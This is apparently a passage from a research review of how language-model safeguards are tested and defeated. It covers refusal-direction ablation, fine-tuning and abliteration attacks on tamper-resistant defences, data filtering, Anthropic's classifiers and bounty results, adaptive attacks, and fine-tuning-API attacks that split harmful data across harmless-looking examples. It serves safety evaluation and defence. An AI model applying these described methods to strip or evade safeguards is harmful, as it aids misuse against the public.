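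The study also tested internal attacks on twelve models from three pretraining runs. Ablating each model's own refusal direction raised the average rate of compliance with plain harmful requests from 26.4% to 94.1%, and every model's rate more than doubled. However, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.16 between a model's compliance after ablation and its average failure rate on jailbreak prompts. The twelve models are a poor test of this relationship because their jailbreak failure rates all lay between 46% and 51%. Even with a wider range, an attack that succeeds on nearly every request would leave little difference between models to use for prediction.

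Models from different runs had refusal directions that were almost at right angles, so removing one model's direction from another had no effect. Chang and colleagues used the two models' activations on the same instructions to calculate a rotation that aligned their activation spaces. After rotation, the direction from the other model passed their test on 11 of the 12 models and produced, on average, about 90% of the effect of the model's own direction. The models seem to have learned similar refusal mechanisms but stored them in different orientations.

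A further experiment connects this mechanism to prompt attacks. For each jailbreak prompt, Chang and colleagues measured how far the activations of two models lay along their own refusal directions. They then adjusted the first model's value to match the second's, prompt by prompt, and checked whether the first model began to fail on the same jailbreaks as the second. They measured the effect as

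(correlation after the edit − correlation before) / (correlation between copies from one run − correlation before)

For example, correlations of 0.82 before the edit, 0.90 after it and 0.984 between copies give (0.90 − 0.82) / (0.984 − 0.82), or about 0.49. The average over twelve ordered pairs of models was 0.492. Assigning the second model's values to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike, so the effect depended on matching each value to its prompt.

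How strongly a prompt activates refusal thus accounts for about half of the difference in which jailbreaks work. This is the best evidence here that ablation and jailbreaks act partly on the same mechanism. It also shows why ablation reveals so little about individual prompts, since it erases the differences in how strongly they activate refusal. A tester might learn more by measuring the activations than by attacking them, although the experiment covered only one dataset at one model size.

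### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

If every jailbreak exploited the same internal weakness, a tester could measure that weakness once and predict attacks that don't yet exist. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a weakness using 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods. The study trained probes on five open-weight models. Probes are small classifiers, and these read a model's activations at the end of a prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed.

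The probes were at least 70% accurate on attack methods they were trained on, and over 80% accurate on three of the models. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes with one method left out and tested them on that method. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a Mistral model without explicit safety training, the probes still averaged 74% to 79%. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks mostly rely on different features of the activations.

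A probe's accuracy could be near 50% even if a common feature exists. A new attack method may shift the activations of all its prompts together, and a probe could then rank the prompts correctly but set the threshold between success and failure in the wrong place. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

They also used the probes to steer the models. The best activation attack raised average compliance with harmful requests from 21.0% to 41.0%, so the features causally affect behaviour. But the strongest jailbreak reached 49.4%. The researchers had limited the steering to strengths that roughly preserved scores on a knowledge test. Stronger steering might have produced more compliance than the jailbreak, but made the model less competent. An activation attack of this kind therefore doesn't give a safe upper estimate of compliance under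 jailbreaks, though it may be a useful predictor.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found more overlap by comparing models instead of attack methods. They ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 20 open-weight models and measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other among the most similar pairs, but only sometimes among less similar pairs.

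The same study also tested whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests made the two more alike internally, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated. This suggests that some weaknesses come from how a model represents text in general, not only from its safety training. If a provider can't test a model directly, the best available substitute is therefore a closely related model, ideally one from the same pretraining run.

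## Benchmarks of safeguards when attackers can change the weights

A tampering result for an open-weight model is relevant even if it doesn't predict how the model responds to prompts, because attackers can tamper with the model too. The important measures are how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard and how capable the model remains afterwards. Developers try to make safeguards harder to remove by using tamper-resistant training or filtering the training data.

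### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, tests safeguards that rely on refusal. It covers 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened with extra safety training. The benchmark runs nine attacks on each model: six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and one attack that perturbs the model's embeddings while it runs. The results below are the highest StrongREJECT scores from 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack, within the 10% limit on lost competence.

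Every model's worst score exceeded 0.74, about what a model would get for answering every request convincingly but in moderate detail. For the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84, so an attacker would not have to choose carefully among them. The most effective was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak technique. It averaged 0.84 and scored highest on 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only a small set of added weights. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safeguards, though much less. Its average score on Llama 3 8B Instruct was 0.35, so a company adapting a model to its own data can erode refusals without intending to.

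The embedding attack was comparatively weak on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This doesn't show that activation attacks are generally weaker than weight attacks, because none of the nine attacks removed a refusal direction. Ablation and steering did far better in several earlier comparisons.

Hossain and colleagues also ran smaller checks on two larger models, with 30 configurations per attack. Under harmful fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8B version. Under jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.89. Size therefore gave no protection in these tests. The larger models' higher scores under fine-tuning may partly reflect better writing. Similarly, among smaller Llama models, chat versions refused about as often as base versions after tampering but scored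 higher because their harmful answers were better.

### How tamper-resistant training is meant to work

Ordinary refusal training makes a model safe at its released weights, but not necessarily at the weights an attacker can reach in a few hundred fine-tuning steps. Tamper-resistant training tries to make those nearby weights safe too. The best-known example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presented it as the first method to give language models strong resistance to a wide range of fine-tuning attacks.

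TAR starts from a model that already has some safeguard, which need not be durable. It then repeats a cycle. It simulates a fine-tuning attack on the current model, measures how unsafe the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is

min over θ of λ₁ × average of S(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

where S is low if the model is still safe after the attack, and the average runs over different simulated attacks. R is low if the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and processes it much as before. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between durability and usefulness.

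TAR treats an attack as adding a fixed change to the weights, so that attack(θ) = θ + Δ. It computes the adjustment that would make the attacked weights safer and applies it to the original weights. TAR uses this approximation because computing exactly how the original weights affect the attack's result would require tracing the effect through every attack step, which takes a great deal of computation.

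The choice of S was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for keeping the attacker's training error high, it learned to make the error spike in the first few steps of the simulated attack. The error then fell quickly, so an attacker who kept training would have succeeded. When they instead rewarded the model for remaining uncertain about the next word of hazardous text, it eventually learned to resist the whole simulated attack. Even then, its training covered only certain kinds and lengths of attack.

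"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR, a training method meant to keep safeguards working after fine-tuning, on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The undefended model scored 70.5% on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them, compared with 61.3% after the attacks for the best rival method. TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

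The benefit was smaller for refusals. Fine-tuning attacks succeeded at an average rate of 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training, and TAR lowered the score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that resistance was uneven against attacks unlike the simulated ones, including some that trained only a small set of added weights. Their threat model also excluded attackers who use prompts.

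### What later tests found

On TamperBench, the TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, the largest reduction among the five hardened models. But its accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Che and colleagues had found the same trade-off in their study of unlearning, where TAR resisted fine-tuning best and damaged the model most.

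This damage also complicates the comparison, because under the 10% limit an attack could lower the TAR model's score by no more than about 1.8 points. That is roughly the size of the sampling error on the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used. The limit may therefore have excluded some successful attacks by chance, making TAR look slightly more durable than it is.

The hardened models in the first test came from their original developers, but in a second test Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. Four of the defences changed the average score under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on the two models with a reported comparison. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to below 10%, yet average scores after attack were still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and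 had no effect on the other two.

Poor settings might explain some of these failures, so the researchers also tuned two of the defences against a deliberately weakened attack. Tuning helped a good deal in some cases. With the Booster defence on Qwen3-8B, it reduced the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But after the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82. These defences may therefore deter an attacker with little harmful data or training time, such as a customer who tries to slip a few harmful examples past a provider's fine-tuning service. They would do little against someone who has the weights and can try again with a stronger attack.

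*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the results developers report for their defences with what other researchers find when they attack the same defences. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences held for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Models that withstood repeated fine-tuning usually lost much of their general knowledge and fluency.

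The gap between developers' claims and later tests is harder to measure because examples and steps are different units. If each step uses 16 examples, 300 steps amount to 4,800 examples, which is in the range that developers claim. TAR's developers claimed resistance to hundreds of steps, so the number of steps alone doesn't contradict the later tests. The disagreement over TAR is mostly about which attacks it resists and how much competence the model loses. Developers test a defence against attacks chosen in advance, or patch it when one succeeds, while outside testers can look for settings in which it has never been tested. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2024 study that retested several of these defences, therefore cautions against relying too heavily on them in their current state.

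### Two attacks that need no fine-tuning

An attacker facing a defence against fine-tuning can also try a different kind of attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested abliteration and prefilling against TAR and a newer defence called SEAM. SEAM links harmful learning to ordinary learning, so that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples also damages its general ability. Abliteration edits the weights without training, so it doesn't trigger this damage.

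The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
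| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

A conference abstract for *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* summarizes the result as a rise from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, which slightly oversimplifies it. In the main results, 97% is the rate for the undefended model, and the highest rate for a defended one is 96%. The 16% comes from TAR on a model with 1 billion parameters. TAR's rate on HarmBench was 29% before any attack, well above the abstract's 10%. Nearly all of the increase came from abliteration, and prefilling added only a few points in most cases.

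The abliteration figures count a request as broken if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model answered it, while the no-attack column is based on one try. The extra tries matter little for SEAM. When Kuo and colleagues picked one edit in advance using separate requests, it succeeded 58% of the time on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench. On HarmBench, one edit succeeded only 8% of the time, but five reached 90%.

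For TAR, the number of tries matters much more. A single edit chosen in advance succeeded on 6% of BeaverTails requests, hardly more than the 5% without an attack. The study also reports inconsistent results for TAR. Its full abliteration rate on HarmBench is 33% in one table and 77% in another. On BeaverTails, its abliteration rate is 26% in the main experiment but 83% in another that used the same base model, though probably different training. The results are therefore strong evidence that SEAM fails against abliteration, and weaker evidence about how badly TAR does. Whatever resistance TAR had came with a large drop in MMLU score, to 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model.

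Kuo and colleagues then built a defence that simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Used alone on the 8-billion-parameter model, it cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at about 77%. When they added it to TAR, abliteration still succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%. Each kind of training helped mostly against the attack it simulated.

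The low prefill rates are weak evidence of safety, because Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening for every request, and it raised the success rate on the undefended model by only 4 to 7 points. When Struppek and colleagues tried a wide range of openings on 50 models, the attack eventually succeeded on almost every request for most models. A better prefill attack might succeed much more often against SEAM and TAR, although nobody has run that comparison on these versions. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

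### Leaving the knowledge out

In the unlearning study by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning restored suppressed knowledge within 16 steps. If a model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach it from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter searched every document for words on a blocklist. In the lighter version, a small classifier then rechecked some flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The stricter version removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

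The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading, but much worse on questions related to biological threats. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid representation rerouting, the strongest competing defence.

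These results concern small, fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and did not train any of the models to chat. The test measures factual knowledge related to biological threats, and a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone carry out an attack.

Filtering training data also works against only some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. Casper and colleagues add that filtering may not work for narrow scientific topics, and that a filter OpenAI tried on its gpt-oss models was ineffective.

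### When an attacker supplies the missing knowledge

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. This attack requires only text, and a model connected to a search tool might find that text without the attacker supplying it.

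Unlike filtering, representation rerouting stopped models from using the abstract, because it disrupts how they process the topic wherever the information comes from, but it failed against fine-tuning. Combining the two methods defended against each attack alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by the abstract.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. But a model might explain the paper, connect it with others or fix mistakes in a plan, and a multiple-choice test measures little of that. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders, so a filtered model might also be worse at finding and using hazardous material. Casper and colleagues know of no study that directly tests this possibility in large models.

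### Later studies of filtering

Later experiments have used safer stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge while trying to preserve biology knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could keep the non-medical parts of a document. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

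The largest token-filtered model had 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. Token filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

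In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found much less durability in absolute terms. They also filtered out medical text, then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with document filtering needed only 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning. On top of filtering, DETER regularly trains the model during pretraining to be worse at predicting medical text. This raised the requirement about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. DETER also lowered scores on biology and general-knowledge tests somewhat more than filtering alone did.

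The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are 3,000 times the 0.10 million here, but the two figures measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning enough to answer questions. The studies also differ in subject, model size and filter. Still, the contrast shows that a durability figure means little unless we also know what the attacker has to recover.

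Instead of filtering out the material, a developer can let the model learn it, confine that knowledge to a small set of parameters, and then delete those parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that fine-tuning recovers the deleted knowledge slowly, even compared with filtered models of equal general ability. A developer could use this method to get two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for open release.

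In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering in specialised biological models, which developers typically release with open weights. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral protein sequences. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins and largely preserved it on others, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. The computing cost of fine-tuning also grew with model size, but was only about $80 for the largest model.

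Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 in computing, assuming that the paper's longest attack is enough and that the attacker already has suitable data. The data requirement may be harder to meet. O'Brien and colleagues used a public research dataset that, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. The obstacle was much smaller for viral proteins, because the missing data was a collection of sequences from a public database. Nobody has established how good an attacker's data must be, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining it would be a serious bottleneck.

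## Tests of models served through an API

Most of the attacks described so far ran on the researchers' own machines, without filters or monitoring. Someone who attacks a model through an API also faces the provider's classifiers and account bans, and the provider can change the safeguards as soon as it learns of a successful attack. A success rate measured on the bare model therefore doesn't apply to the service, and even a rate measured on the service may be outdated once the safeguards change.

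Bans also change the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the provider bans the account after a failed attempt with probability b. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the provider never bans accounts, a patient attacker is almost certain to succeed eventually. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to about 34%. With three accounts it rises to about 72%, so bans work much better if the provider checks customers' identities to stop one attacker from opening several accounts.

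### Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed public results concern Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). These are language models fine-tuned to recognise harmful content. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block, and use another model to generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's input, and the other scores the reply token by token as the model writes it and can stop a harmful answer partway through.

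Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one attack strategy that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, and very probably more than 3,000. No participant got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got more than six with about as much detail as an unguarded model.

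The researchers traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a bug in the service, which could send users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Testing the model and classifiers without the rest of the service would have missed the bug.

The 405 red-teaming participants in the 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues attacked a prototype that refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. The study's reported increases of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on real traffic and 23.7% in compute come from a later version that the participants never attacked. In an automated test, that later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

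*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on a version of the 2025 design, and this time testers found universal jailbreaks. The researchers then built and tested three replacements. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and universal if it got such answers to all eight.

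| System | Attack queries | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals on real traffic | Compute, relative to the 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
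| Probe first, classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

In the last system, a probe checks every exchange using activations that the guarded model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. It passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This defence relies on the provider's access to the model's internals, so it works only while the provider runs the model.

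Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this last system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. The system flagged about one query in 2,000 during a month of real traffic, slightly more than the two systems before it.

The newer design's saving in compute is much clearer than its effect on serious jailbreaks. At the 2025 design's rate, we would expect 3.7 serious jailbreaks from 198,000 queries, and would see one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the organisers changed the questions and payments between rounds.

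Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing doesn't establish the worst case either. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one per 580 hours, which is roughly a week's work for a team of 15.

The hours needed to find a jailbreak also depend on who is testing. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

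A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may still produce poor answers. The researchers tested two attacks of the kinds that had evaded the 2025 design. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and the other cut it to 32%. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

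Many developers test a safeguard on a fixed list of known jailbreaks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is. They took 12 published defences and designed or tuned an attack for each. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

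Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. One, a specially optimised system prompt, let through 98% of attacks, and the other, Circuit Breakers, let through 100%. The remaining ten were meant to stop, or were tested against, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else.

The second failure bears on the earlier comparison of prompts with tampering, because Circuit Breakers is the method described above as representation rerouting. When Piras and colleagues tested a rerouted Mistral model, tampering worked far better than either prompt attack, and it was unclear whether a better prompt attack would work as well. The 100% result suggests that one could, although the two studies may have used different models. If one could, the tampering test had already exposed a weakness that prompts could also exploit.

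Nasr and colleagues also attacked four filters that screen text before it reaches a model. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. But the attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a provider can hide, and nobody banned the attacker's account. The filters were also mostly small models, so the result doesn't directly apply to Anthropic's classifiers, which people had attacked with money at stake and time to adapt.

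Human attackers remained better than automated ones. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 competition participants collectively succeeded every time. A provider that runs only automated tests would probably underestimate what a determined group could do.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

A success rate close to 100% doesn't show whether a safeguard took minutes or weeks to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, therefore reports how long its experts took to break a system. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse to one leading model. For another model released six months later, they had to develop a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

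The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The extra hours only delay an attack, but they may discourage casual attackers, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. The delay also gives a provider time to notice the attempts and ban the account.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the institute's other tests showed uneven progress. Some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. The same model could be much easier to break on topics other than biology. More capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work a company puts into its safeguards.

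Safeguards were still uneven in 2026, when Timm and colleagues estimated that universal jailbreaks for some leading models cost less than $300 to find. We therefore learn little about a model's safety from the fact that it is served through an API unless we also know which safeguards its provider has applied to which topics.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5 lacks some of them. Comparing the two therefore shows the effect of those safeguards on the same model.

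When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request in a restricted area, they pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. On tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answered the requests. The safeguards therefore remove the new model's advantage in hacking for users who don't try to get around them.

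An external bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent harmful hacking requests, both plain and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. By Nasr and colleagues' reasoning, this second result is weak evidence because the techniques were a fixed set that attackers had not adapted to the new safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief initial testing. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

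A less serious bypass led Anthropic to take both models offline within three days of their release. Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the order.

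Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. No developer could have made this fix to copies of a model that people had already downloaded. The 99% figure covers only that one known technique, though, and the new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

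The bypass seems to have given attackers very little. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Counting successful jailbreaks would give this case the same weight as one that exposed abilities no other model had.

To separate such cases, Anthropic has drafted a scale of jailbreak severity from 0 to 4. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion is rated zero overall, so the scale accounts for marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from existing models and tools.

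The rating for the same answer can change over time. Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, if a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been rated severe. It would be rated zero now because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

The next version kept the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, testing by the company and outside organisations produced no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the top level on the scale. Less severe jailbreaks could still exist, even a universal one that is hard to find or use, so this claim differs from the earlier one that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

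Anthropic also made the safeguards less restrictive. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them, and its cyber safeguards interrupt coding sessions about 60% less often than the previous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) had already announced about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model. These changes make the model more useful for legitimate work, but red-teaming results for the old settings may not hold for the new ones.

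### Attacks that nobody reports

Bounty participants submit their jailbreaks to get paid. Criminals have no such incentive, so a provider learns of their successes only if its monitoring catches them. The 0.05% flag rate for the 2026 classifiers includes false alarms and excludes any harmful exchanges the classifiers missed, so a low rate could mean that few people are attacking the service or that some attacks are going undetected.

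Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims instead to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests.

With version 5.1, Anthropic relaxed this rule for some enterprise customers. A new system will store their data on infrastructure they control, and by default they will do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. Anthropic says the new system will still detect misuse, but in the meantime a slow attack through one of these accounts may be harder to spot.

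Even when a provider sees a harmful answer, it may not know how much harm followed. Both classifier studies graded answers by comparing them with a checklist of expected details. The UK institute warns that its measure, compliance with harmful requests, doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Fine-tuning through the provider

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that customers could remove a closed model's refusals through its provider's fine-tuning API, sometimes without intending to. Providers responded by screening the training data and filtering the fine-tuned model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI, for instance, rejects a dataset if too many of its examples break the company's usage policies.

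Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that no check of this kind can be enough if it looks at examples one at a time. An attacker can spread harmful information over many examples that are each harmless.

Davies and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted their data. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 98.4% of 61 multiple-choice questions about explosives. When the researchers added two monitors, one for policy violations and one for anything suspicious, the rate fell only to 96.7%. The same monitors reduced the rate for an older covert attack that used a cipher from 62.3% to 16.4%.

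The attack got the model to choose among given answers, not write instructions, so it shows that forbidden information can leak past the checks but not that an attacker could conveniently get a full set of directions. The researchers suggest a way to extend it to free text but did not test it, and they don't consider the attack the most practical one available. Their argument doesn't rule out providers looking for patterns across a whole dataset or account, though this is harder because datasets are large and attackers can vary their examples or mix in irrelevant ones.

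Some providers still offered fine-tuning of leading models in early 2026. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change a separate classifier, which can still block harmful text that it recognises. A probe may be more fragile, because it reads the activations of the model that the customer has altered. Prompt-based red-teaming wouldn't reveal this problem, so a provider that offers fine-tuning needs to test the altered model together with its filters, as well as the model it normally serves.

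### Stolen weights

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without the provider's classifiers. We would learn a great deal about what the thief could do from a tampering test, but nothing from the thousands of hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers.

The provider's main protection is to prevent theft of the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic said that it requires two people to approve access to its weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that copying such large files would take longer and be easier to notice. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence that such measures work, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

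Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic reports that this often involves thousands of fake accounts. Fable 5's classifiers send suspected attempts to Opus. From version 5.1, new API accounts also can't edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, which blocks one known technique. A distilled copy may be weaker than the original, but whoever makes it can release it without safeguards.

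## Open-weight releases: the gpt-oss pre-release test and the GLM-5.3 record

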